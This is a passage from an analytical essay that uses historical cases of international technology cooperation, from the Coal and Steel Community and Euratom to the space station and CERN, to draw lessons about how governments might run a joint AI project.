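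They also explain that governments were willing to grant such strong powers in 1981 partly because the treaty was due to expire, so ministers did not have to fear that the Commission would keep the powers indefinitely. An end date might likewise persuade governments to give a joint AI facility stronger inspection or enforcement powers, but members would have less to lose by cheating as the date approached.

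The members also cooperated in response to outside pressure. When the United States complained about cheap European steel in the 1960s, they negotiated jointly, presumably because American retaliation might have affected them all. Members of an AI project could also find it useful to negotiate with the United States as a group over chips and access to models.

The European Coal and Steel Community had more influence through its legal texts than through its policies. Negotiators of the European Economic Community (EEC) used its treaty as a template and copied its preliminary ruling procedure, which lets a national court ask the European court how to interpret the members' shared law. In coal and steel, the court did little to bring the members closer together. It heard 226 cases between 1953 and 1963, but only five or six a year for the rest of the decade. In the EEC, however, the procedure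 became extremely important and helped the court extend its powers.

The EEC copied the Coal and Steel Community's institutions selectively. The High Authority could fine companies and withhold payments, whereas the EEC's Commission could only bring a case against a government, which might end in a declaration that it had broken its obligations. Governments evidently wanted the new organisation to have less common authority, even though its task was wider.

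The Community belongs on step 3 rather than step 4, even though the same six states signed a new agreement in a broader field, the EEC. Moravcsik explains the EEC by growing trade between industrial countries, which does not require any influence from coal and steel. Guzzetti quotes another explanation from the French economist Pierre Uri, who described the common market as partly a by-product of a bargain. Germany would accept Euratom only as part of something broader, and French interest in Euratom made the common market easier for France to accept.

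The strongest case for a larger effect concerns security. Alter and Steinberg quote the historian John Gillingham, who believed that the Community had little economic effect but that the Schuman Plan ended the rivalry over heavy industry and led to partnership between France and Germany. This may well be right, and it would matter more than the steel regulations. But it is hard to test because American aid and fear of the Soviet Union were also pushing the two countries together.

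Alter and Steinberg also suggest, more tentatively, that the High Authority's weakness may have made governments less afraid of further integration. Governments saw that the Council could control the Authority and that nobody enforced rules they did not want. If Alter and Steinberg are right, members learned from the project that common institutions posed little threat to their independence. Members of a shared AI facility might draw the opposite conclusion if its staff could switch off a member's access.

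### Urenco and uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment is a closer precedent for frontier AI than particle physics is, because enriched uranium can fuel power stations or go into bombs. In the 1950s the six members of the Coal and Steel Community considered building an enrichment plant together. Guzzetti recounts that they dropped the plan after the United States offered to sell them all the enriched uranium they needed. Joint enrichment came up again in the early 1970s, when British, Dutch and German work on centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it at high speed, had made a new method available. The three countries shared the technology through a joint organisation, Urenco, under the Treaty of Almelo.

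Later treaties extended the arrangement, but they too concerned enrichment, so Urenco is mainly an example of persistence (step 2). Its members also had a good reason to stay together that did not depend on trust or habit. Each wanted a supply of nuclear fuel, and all three had already worked on the same method. Any member that broke the agreement would have put the shared technology at risk, as in the sixth mechanism listed earlier.

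The project did not keep the technology safe. The engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used the technology in its nuclear weapons programme. Unlike the thief in the earlier game-theory example, neither Khan nor Pakistan was a member of the project, so neither had a share in it to lose. Model weights would be even easier to carry away than centrifuge designs, and a thief could use them without building thousands of precise machines. Members of a joint AI project would need to protect it against their own employees and contractors, as well as decide what to do about a government that cheated.

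Urenco also did not unite the European states that wanted to enrich uranium. In 1973 Belgium, France and Italy set up a separate organisation, Eurodif, with Spain and Sweden. It used an older method, gaseous diffusion, and its plant opened in 1979. This split five of the six founding members of the Coal and Steel Community, with Germany and the Netherlands in Urenco and Belgium, France and Italy in Eurodif. France had already built a diffusion plant, almost entirely for military purposes, so it had its own reason to prefer that method. But two decades of cooperation on coal and steel had not been enough to bring the five countries into one project.

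## Cases in which cooperation stopped or the partners became competitors

In four of the five cases below, governments shared a technology and later stopped sharing its most valuable part. In the fifth, the Baruch Plan, they never started sharing. Like the famous successes, these cases cannot show how common their outcomes are, but they can help us tell whether working together failed to create enough trust or something outside the project changed so much that no arrangement would have survived.

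### The wartime atomic partnership

In 1941 Britain started the first project to design an atomic bomb and encouraged the United States to start its own. The American programme soon became much larger, and Washington began to withhold information. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* shows that in February 1943 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, asked President Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins to resume cooperation, and had to ask again in March.

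Churchill and Roosevelt reached an agreement in Quebec that August. The two countries would never use the bomb against each other, and neither would use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian set the programme and allocated scarce materials. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange everything they knew. But the committee had to approve separate arrangements for sharing information about building and running large plants, which Britain would need for a bomb of its own.

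The agreement said little about what would happen after the war. Because the United States was paying most of the cost, Churchill let the American president set the terms on which Britain could profit commercially from atomic energy. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides chose to end it. But they recorded this in a private memorandum, Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not at first find their copy.

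*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history by Arneson, reports that in November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain, which was starting its own atomic programme, took this to include help with plutonium reactors. Truman replied that he had meant only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less on sharing information, which would have benefited Britain.

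Congress settled the matter in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) shows that even industrial information could be shared only after the world had "effective and enforceable safeguards" against its use for destruction. The law made no exception for Britain. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an online encyclopedia article, says that the Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement, and that Brien McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if the Senate had seen it. McMahon may have exaggerated to please a disappointed ally. Truman's government knew about the agreement and still refused to help with reactors. But a ratified treaty would have been harder to ignore than a secret agreement between two leaders.

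Britain did have uranium ore. From July 1946 the two countries divided new supplies equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. When talks reopened in late 1947, most of the American aims that Arneson lists concerned ore. Under the arrangement of January 1948, the United States received most of the new supply and Britain ran down its stockpile. In return, Britain got information in nine areas, though less than it wanted. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

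By then Britain was building its own atomic bomb. A small group of ministers had decided to do so in January 1947, and William Penney, who had worked at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, led the design. Britain first tested the bomb off Australia in October 1952. Congress had slightly relaxed the ban on sharing the year before (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 235*, 1951), but Britain still could not obtain weapon designs. In November 1957, a month after the launch of Sputnik, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. The two governments signed the Mutual Defense Agreement in July 1958.

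That agreement is still in force. The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has with any country and says it has been amended ten times. According to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), the latest amendment removed the end date for transfers of nuclear materials and equipment. American law still requires an ally that receives such military information to make "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence, according to Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). To receive weapon designs, the ally must also have already made substantial progress by itself.

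A joint project can end because it taught one partner enough to work alone. Suppose two states can together produce something worth 10. If they worked separately, the stronger would get 5 and the weaker 1, a total of 6. Cooperation then adds 4, and many ways of dividing the 10 leave both better off. Now suppose the project teaches the stronger state enough to get 9.5 alone. The two would get 10.5 by working separately, so no division of the 10 can give both at least what they would get alone, and the stronger state may leave even if it trusts its partner completely.

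American behaviour mostly fits this pattern. The United States became more generous in 1948, when it needed ore, and in 1958, when it faced a stronger Soviet Union and Britain had a hydrogen bomb to contribute. The 1943 agreement fits less well, because the Americans could probably have finished the bomb without British help. Roosevelt seems to have valued the wider alliance enough to share anyway, but that reason depended on the war and on Roosevelt himself.

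The two countries remained close allies throughout, so a lack of goodwill is a poor explanation for the break. Spying added to American caution. Police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union, while Congress was considering the McMahon bill. The end of the war would have strained any agreement, but a ratified treaty with clear peacetime rules might have preserved more of the cooperation. Weaker members of a joint AI project would need similar rules, and would also need to contribute something the leading member could not easily replace. The Netherlands, for example, has the only company that makes machines for printing the most advanced chips.

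### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was closing the American programme to Britain, the US government was proposing international ownership of atomic energy. The idea came from *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, published in March 1946 by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company.

The report's main argument was that if states could legally run enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out whether a government intended to divert the uranium to bombs, which it could do quickly. The report instead proposed that only an international authority be allowed to mine uranium and run dangerous plants. Any such plant under national control would then be proof of a violation, whatever the government intended. The authority would license safer activities, such as medical research. It would also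 spread its plants among countries so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a revised version to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. His version added the demand that no state be able to veto the punishment of violators. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal five days later.

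| Question | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The international authority owns or manages mines and dangerous plants | States keep their own |
| Disarmament | The United States gives up its bombs in stages, after controls are working | States ban the bomb and destroy existing ones first |
| Inspection | International inspectors have wide access | National enforcement at first; from 1947, periodic international inspection as well |
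| Punishment | No veto | The veto in the Security Council remains |

The order of these steps mattered most. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would still have known how to make more. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether others were secretly building them. The dispute over the veto mattered less, because punishing a great power would probably have meant war under any voting rules.

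In December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union went on to build its own bomb.

No authority was ever set up, so the case can't show whether joint work creates trust. It does show how hard it is to begin with the most sensitive activity. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, groups coordinated better when stakes rose in small steps, whereas this plan required two rivals to share the most dangerous technology of the time almost at once. A more gradual offer might well have failed too, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

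The plan also affected the partnership with Britain. Arneson records that when British officials asked for information in April 1946, the Americans answered that a new agreement between the two countries might endanger the United Nations talks. This may have been partly an excuse, but it suggests that governments negotiating a worldwide AI organisation should decide early which smaller agreements will continue in the meantime.

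### Euratom

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) put part of the ownership idea into practice among friendly states. Its treaty, which took effect in January 1958, made the Community the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium for civil use. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community founded it to build up a nuclear industry together, and Guzzetti writes that they expected more from it than from the common market agreed at the same time.

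Three experts appointed by the governments proposed nuclear power stations with a capacity of 15 million kilowatts within ten years. By 1968 the members had 2.2 million. One reason was cheap oil, which removed the urgency created by the closure of the Suez Canal in 1956. Cheap oil would have slowed any plan for nuclear power, however well its members cooperated.

But the members also disagreed about what Euratom was for. France wanted it to support French reactors and keep watch on German nuclear work, without interfering in France's own weapons programme. Hadjilambrinos (2020) argues in *Energy as a functional area for European integration* that the other five accepted much of this as their side of the bargain over the common market. They then distrusted French motives and kept the separate nuclear agreements with outside countries that they were supposed to transfer to Euratom.

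Any member government could block Euratom's programmes, because the Commission, its executive, proposed them and the Council of ministers approved them, in practice unanimously. Euratom had no income of its own, unlike the Coal and Steel Community, and its first five-year research budget was less than a quarter of what the members were spending separately in the same fields. It spread that money over many subjects and four research centres, in Italy, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands.

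In 1961 Étienne Hirsch, the French president of Euratom's Commission, asked France for information so that inspectors could check its nuclear sites. President de Gaulle refused on grounds of national defence. Hirsch replied that the treaty required France to provide the information. According to Guzzetti, de Gaulle then asked when Hirsch's term ended and dictated a note saying that it should not be renewed. A more compliant successor took over in January 1962.

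Members also argued over which reactor to build. France favoured a type that ran on natural uranium, so that it would not need American fuel. Most of the others preferred American reactors, which were cheaper but used enriched uranium. Euratom had signed an agreement with the United States in 1958 to build large plants of proven types. France regarded the agreement as help for a competitor. The Commission tried to stay neutral and in 1966 still said that neither type had a decisive advantage.

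Euratom had hoped to avoid the quarrel by developing Orgel, a European design for a heavy-water reactor cooled by an organic liquid. The Commission presented it to industry only in October 1965, after companies had chosen their reactors. When the Commission invited bids for a prototype two years later, only the firms that had built the project's experimental reactor replied. The Council abandoned Orgel in 1969. A joint AI laboratory could face the same difficulty if its members' companies and ministries had already built their systems around another developer's model.

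Euratom's smaller members increasingly demanded "fair return", meaning contracts in proportion to their contributions. They had reason to, because reactor research would mainly benefit countries with companies able to build reactors. France answered that contracts should go to the most experienced research centres, many of which were French. In 1965 the Commission asked for another 50 million units of account, the Community's common currency unit, and received 5.5 million. Governments then approved spending month by month, which made it impossible to start new projects. Even France eventually bought American reactor technology for its power stations, while the German company KWU began competing with the American firms whose designs it had licensed.

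Some of Euratom's functions did last. Its inspectors still check civil nuclear material. Outside pressure helped, because the United States required inspection of the fuel it supplied and accepted Euratom's inspectors as the ones to do it. The treaty also gave a Supply Agency the exclusive right to make contracts for nuclear materials, but governments never accepted this monopoly, and the agency survived with a much smaller role.

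Fusion research was Euratom's clearest success. Euratom coordinated all the main fusion laboratories in the member states, which led to the Joint European Torus, a large experimental machine set up as a joint undertaking in 1978. Fusion was too expensive for one country and too far from commercial use for members to compete for the market. From 1969 Euratom also let governments choose which programmes to join. Later European research programmes took a similar form, which puts Euratom on step 3 of the scale as well as step 2.

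General distrust does not fully explain Euratom's difficulties, because five of its six members also belonged to CERN and were friendly enough to keep it going throughout Euratom's worst years. CERN operated on one site and shared knowledge that no company was about to sell, while Euratom was supposed to share the basis of a future industry in which its two largest members meant to compete.

### China's part in Galileo

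The European Union began Galileo, its satellite navigation system, to avoid relying on the American military's Global Positioning System (GPS). China signed an agreement to join in October 2003 and promised about €200 million. This was a small share of the cost, then estimated at more than €3 billion, but China's participation also gave Europe political support and a large potential market. China worked mostly on civil applications and some equipment, and in 2004 it gained a place in the body that managed Galileo's development.

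China had no access to the most sensitive part of Galileo, an encrypted signal for governments, police and armed forces, and no say in its security. The United States strongly objected to Chinese involvement in anything with military uses. At the end of 2006, an EU authority took over from the development body, and China lost its seat. In 2007, plans for private companies to pay for much of Galileo collapsed, and the EU decided to pay for the whole system itself. This made Chinese money less useful and left Chinese companies with little prospect of important contracts.

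China already had its own navigation system, BeiDou, and had launched its first two satellites in 2000. In April 2007 it launched the first satellite of a larger version, which it planned to operate on radio frequencies that overlapped with those for Galileo's encrypted signal. International rules give advantages to whoever uses a frequency first, so the former partners were in dispute over the overlapping frequencies. BeiDou began serving Asia and the Pacific at the end of 2012, four years before Galileo began its first services, and covered the world by 2020.

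China would probably have built its larger BeiDou system even if it had not been excluded. It was working on BeiDou before it joined Galileo, and its armed forces had the same reason to avoid depending on Europe that Europe had to avoid depending on the United States. Better treatment might have delayed the larger system or made it more compatible. The partnership may even have helped China build BeiDou. A 2013 Reuters investigation reported that China had bought atomic clocks for BeiDou from a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo.

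The two sides kept working to make their civil signals compatible, which allows an ordinary phone to use both systems, but little other cooperation survived. They could have done that work without a shared system, since both also coordinate signals with the United States and Russia. A shared AI facility could face the same problem if it sold computing time to a rival state but denied that state access to the models. The rival would contribute money and learn something, but it would still want a facility that nobody else could shut it out of.

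### The Future Combat Air System

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project of France, Germany and Spain, collapsed for reasons other than suspicion between rivals. French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Angela Merkel launched it in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The partners planned a new fighter, drones to fly with it and a "combat cloud" to connect them. The project was expected to cost about €100 billion.

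UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* (2026) reports that in 2019 the two main companies agreed that Dassault, a French company, would lead work on the fighter and Airbus would lead work on the drones and the cloud. They expected to fly a demonstration aircraft in 2026. When Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries, which changed the balance of power, but the partners had not settled which company could overrule the other. Airbus resisted Dassault's demand for effective control over the fighter, and the companies also disagreed over intellectual property.

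The figures in the dispute over work shares are uncertain. *Koniec programu FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale* (2026), on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, reports that Dassault wanted 80% of the work, citing its technical lead, while Germany insisted on the equal shares already agreed. Báo Mới's *Tương lai nào cho máy bay chiến đấu thế hệ thứ sáu*, which draws on a Chinese military website, adds that France was reluctant to share design data and source code, and that Germany feared it would merely fund the project. Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit the better-documented struggle over control.

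The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could land on an aircraft carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, while Germany needed neither capability. By 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was openly asking whether his air force needed a new crewed fighter at all (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Germany had also ordered American F-35 jets in 2022, which made it less dependent on the joint aircraft for some tasks.

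After months of failed mediation, Merz and Macron agreed in June 2026 to end the joint fighter. *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (AFP, 2026) cites a German official who said the two leaders had accepted that the companies would not reach an agreement. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, also blamed industry. He told French and German members of parliament in November that the founders had paid too much attention to the project's "ideological superstructure" and too little to its organisation and contracts. *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes* (Sprenger, 2026) quotes him as saying that Germany would not set up a programme this way again. Pistorius had an interest in clearing the governments of blame. The governments had approved the project while wanting different things from it, and no contract between companies could have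 solved that problem.

France now plans to build its own fighter, which should fly conventional missions by 2040. Dassault's chief executive claims it would cost well below €50 billion, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). That estimate comes from a company that wants the work, and it is not directly comparable with the €100 billion for FCAS, which covered much more than a fighter. But if French leaders believed they could build the aircraft alone, they had less reason to compromise. This resembles the American position after 1945, except that France acquired the ability mainly by building its own earlier aircraft.

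Germany is looking for new partners and may join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan, or build an aircraft through Airbus with other Europeans. Pistorius worries that German entry could delay GCAP unacceptably, according to dpa's *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026). German officials reportedly prefer a new project, perhaps with Sweden, because the GCAP partners have already divided the work, according to Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace con* (2026). That aircraft would arrive several years later. Spain, whose aircraft industry is tied to Airbus, is waiting for Germany to choose.

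On 30 November Merz and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, asked their defence ministers to work with industry to explore German membership of GCAP (Yeni Şafak, *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program*, 2026). Germany expects to decide by the end of March 2027. It evidently still wants joint projects after its failure with France, but is now looking for other partners.

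France and Germany still intend to cooperate on the combat cloud. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, told parliament in October that the years of work had not been wasted and that French teams would use what they had learned about stealth, drones and communications. He said he had a very good relationship with his German counterpart and that both wanted common requirements for the cloud. The two air forces seem to have learned to work together, but their commanders could not decide which company controlled the fighter. Neofunctionalists expected ties between officials to produce further cooperation. Here, those ties helped to save only the combat cloud, which left each country free to build its own aircraft.

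Russia's war against Ukraine and worsening relations with the United States gave both governments stronger reasons to cooperate, so no outside shock explains the end of the joint fighter project. They also had decades of experience with each other, as they did when they split over uranium enrichment in the 1970s. A shared AI model could cause a similar dispute if one member's company had most of the expertise and another member expected equal control for equal payment. Before construction, members would need to agree on what the model must do, who could see its code and weights, and how votes would change when another state joined.

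## Joint projects between rivals, and what separates the cases

Kinne's treaty data suggest that governments learn most from cooperating with states they hardly know. If so, joint projects between rivals should be especially informative to both governments. The United States has run joint technical projects with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, since the 1970s. Following these two rivals through several projects helps show whether one project led to the next and what happened when relations got worse.

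### Apollo-Soyuz and the agreement that lapsed

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. The crews visited each other for two days and carried out five joint experiments. The mission grew out of an American proposal for a common docking system, which would let either country rescue the other's crews. According to NASA, President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, committed their countries to the mission on 24 May 1972, as part of a wider agreement on space.

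That was one of 11 science and technology agreements that the two governments signed between 1972 and 1974, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for the US Congress. Relations were already improving, so the mission was more a result of better relations than a cause of them.

In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union renewed their space agreement for five years and began planning a larger project, in which the American Space Shuttle would visit a Soviet Salyut space station. They hoped to fly the first mission in 1981. But by 1978 they were quarrelling over human rights, and the White House, unsure it wanted to be seen as the Soviet Union's partner in another high-profile flight, gradually dropped the plan. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and after Poland's communist government declared martial law,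 the United States let the space agreement expire in 1982. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that space cooperation had far-reaching effects on foreign policy.

Some smaller projects lasted longer. Soviet satellites carried American biological experiments on four flights between 1975 and 1983, the last of them after the agreement had lapsed. The Americans had no crewed flights between Apollo-Soyuz and 1981, so they valued Soviet data on the effects of long spaceflights on bones and the heart. In October 1984, when relations were very poor, the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Canada extended a joint satellite system for locating ships and aircraft in distress. The system was useful to all four countries, and their leaders could continue it without appearing in public with an adversary.

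AmericaSpace's *Partners in Space* (2015) credits Apollo-Soyuz with laying the groundwork for later cooperation in orbit. The technical link is the docking mechanism. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, who led the Soviet work on it, later developed the version that joined the Shuttle to the Russian station Mir in 1995. This puts Apollo-Soyuz on step 3 of the scale, because others reused one of its standards. But by 1995 twenty years had passed and the Soviet Union had collapsed. The shared docking design made the later flights easier, but it didn't give either government a reason to want them.

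### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they were complying, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. The main American objection was that nobody could measure Soviet tests accurately enough from abroad.

Seismologists estimate the power of an explosion from the waves that reach distant recording stations. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) give the general formula:

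M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the measured magnitude, q is the power of the explosion in kilotons, and A and B are constants from earlier tests. The correction allows for local geology. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so an explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan looks larger. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. An error of that size at a Soviet site would have made a lawful test appear to be twice the limit.

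To work out the correction, each side needed to know the true power of some of the other's explosions. The treaty provided for exchanging this data only after ratification, but some American senators did not want to ratify it until they had more confidence in the measurements.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The specialists' solution was to have each side measure an explosion at the other's test site. The United States favoured CORRTEX, a method that estimates a bomb's power from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby, while the Soviet Union favoured seismic measurement. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that either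 method could be used and that those that proved accurate would become part of the treaty's verification system.

The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million and quoted an American participant as saying his side had never seen Soviet yields before. After the second test, the White House declared CORRTEX a success (Reagan Library, 1988), though the United States was judging its own preferred method.

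In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that allowed both CORRTEX and seismic measurements. The treaty took effect that December. The protocol is easy to trace back to the experiment because the governments had said in advance how they would use the results. That places the experiment on step 3, even though it lasted only a few weeks and both sides were free to stop afterwards.

The experiment's effect on the wider dispute is less certain. Van der Vink and Paine argue that measurement was never the main obstacle. The estimates for Soviet tests all fell within the range expected if every test had obeyed the limit. In their view, the Reagan administration opposed further restrictions and used doubts about measurement to postpone them. If so, the experiment removed an excuse, and the improvement in relations under Mikhail Gorbachev explains both the experiment and the treaty. The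 Soviet Union had also conducted its last test in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect.

Rival states could use the same procedure for AI. They could agree to write the more accurate testing method into a treaty, and then each run its own safety tests on the same models. They would not have to own anything jointly, although each would learn something about the other's testing methods.

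### The nuclear laboratories

Contacts between the weapons laboratories became much closer after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 the directors of two American and two Russian laboratories visited each other's sites. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the American laboratory at Los Alamos, describes the visits in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Nuclear cooperation essential*. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, the laboratories wanted to make Russian weapons and materials safer, stop them from spreading, and do scientific research together.

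Hecker (2023) writes in his *Epilogue* that none of the West's main fears came true. Nobody stole a Russian nuclear weapon, little material went missing, and few experts sold their knowledge abroad. Hecker helped lead the work, so he is not a neutral judge. Loyal Russian staff or a recovering Russian state might also have prevented most of these dangers anyway. But the locks, fences and accounting systems installed with American help could remain useful after the partnership ended, because they do not depend on friendship between governments.

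The partnership broke down over Ukraine. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Energy Department slowed several projects that would have sent American and Russian scientists to each other's laboratories, according to the Pulitzer Center. At the end of that year, Russia declined further American help at most of its nuclear sites. In October 2016, it suspended an agreement on nuclear research. Hecker (2016) called the suspension unwise but noted that the two countries were still working together to convert Russian-built research reactors in third countries.

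By then Russia could pay for its own guards and fences, and many Russian officials disliked having American inspectors at secret sites. Neither government would lose a machine or income by ending the joint work. The United States still had an interest in Russian nuclear security, but it could not do the work without Russian permission.

In *Why the US should keep cooperating with Russia on nuclear security*, Davis and Hecker (2014) report that all their Russian colleagues, some of whom they had known for 25 years, defended Moscow's actions in Ukraine. The two groups agreed to differ and went back to discussing nuclear dangers. Long cooperation had taught them to work together despite serious disagreement, but it had not led them to the same view of the conflict.

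### From Mir to the International Space Station

The space partnership survived the same crisis. It had resumed with Shuttle-Mir, in which the American Shuttle docked with Mir nine times between 1995 and 1998 and seven American astronauts lived on Mir. A fire and a collision in 1997 endangered the crews, but the programme continued. It gave both agencies practice before they began to assemble the International Space Station in 1998 with Europe, Japan and Canada. This resembles the gradual approach that did well in the laboratory experiments.

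The United States also used membership of the station to influence Russian behaviour elsewhere. It wanted to keep Russian engineers in work and stop them from helping other countries build missiles. While negotiating its entry in 1993, Russia agreed to withhold rocket-engine technology from India and follow international limits on missile exports. This is the fifth mechanism on the earlier list, in which a state accepts rules as a condition of joining.

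The United States then found it hard to enforce those rules. In 2000 Congress barred NASA from paying Russia for work on the station unless the president certified that Russia was trying to stop weapons technology from reaching Iran. But NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 and needed seats on the Soyuz, so in 2005 Congress made an exception. From 2011, when the shuttle retired, until 2020, only Russian spacecraft could carry crews to the station. In April 2014 NASA suspended most of its contacts with Russia over Crimea but exempted the station. This dependence kept the project going, but it also meant the United States could not credibly threaten to exclude Russia.

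The two countries also depend on each other to run the station. The Russian section has engines that raise the station's orbit, and the American section supplies electricity to the Russian one. Either side could try to replace what the other provides, but it would have to do so while the station is in orbit with people aboard.

### Four projects after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put all the remaining joint projects under pressure at once. European governments kept working with Russia on the space station and the ITER fusion reactor, but ended their cooperation on the ExoMars mission and at CERN. Because the same governments took part in all four, differences in how friendly they were towards Russia cannot explain the different outcomes very well. This makes the comparison better than most in the historical record.

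| Project | Terms of the partnership | Dependence on Russia | Cost of ending it | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | Treaty; a partner may leave with a year's notice | High, in both directions | Possible loss of the station | Russia stays until 2030 |
| ITER | Treaty with no way to expel a member | Specialised parts | Replacement parts, delay and a legal dispute | Russia remains a full member |
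| ExoMars | Agreement between space agencies | Rocket and landing platform | New equipment and about six years' delay | Europe plans to launch in 2028 without Russia |
| CERN | Five-year agreement, ended by six months' notice | Limited | Loss of some scientists and contributions | Ended in November 2024, except for the Dubna institute |

Russian officials threatened several times to leave the International Space Station, but in July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, agreed to carry each other's crew members. This ensures that someone trained to run each section is aboard even if one country's spacecraft cannot fly. In October 2026 Roscosmos announced a fourth extension, until 2030, according to Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС*.

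Russia had planned to stop using its section of the ISS in 2028, but in September 2026 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, said that it would continue for two more years at the Americans' request (Vedomosti, *Баканов*, 2026). Air leaks on the ageing station have strained relations (The Moscow Times, *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030*, 2026). Russia is also preparing its own station, at a cost of about $6.35 billion, and plans to launch the first module in 2028 (Infobae, *Rusia aprueba extender la explotación de su segmento en la EEI*, 2026).

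ITER's founding agreement has no provision for removing a member. Ambrose reports that a White House spokesperson confirmed this in 2022, and that the US government let partnerships continue where binding agreements required them. A member may leave, but a Russian official responsible for the project told TASS that a departing member would still have to deliver everything it had promised. Europe cannot easily leave either, because the reactor is in France and Europe pays 45.6% of the construction cost.

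The way members contribute also makes Russia difficult to replace. According to ITER, nine-tenths of contributions are finished parts, systems or buildings. Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene* explains that Russia's share is only 9.1% but includes a large magnet coil and devices for heating the reactor's fuel. Another member would have to learn to make such parts as well as pay for them. Critics see this dependence as a weakness, and European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) objects that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier since the invasion.

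ExoMars shows that technical dependence alone is not enough to save a project. A European rover was due to leave for Mars in September 2022 on a Russian rocket and land on a Russian platform. The European Space Agency suspended the launch in March and ended its cooperation with Roscosmos on the mission in July. The decision was expensive because the rover was almost ready. But Europe could store the rover safely while it found another way to land it, an option the space station's partners did not have with the station.

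CERN could end its cooperation more easily. Russia was an observer there, not a member state, though the relationship dated back to 1967. CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). CERN explains that its cooperation agreement with Russia renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave notice at least six months before it expired. CERN's members could therefore let the agreement expire on 30 November 2024 without breaking a treaty. This affected about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024).

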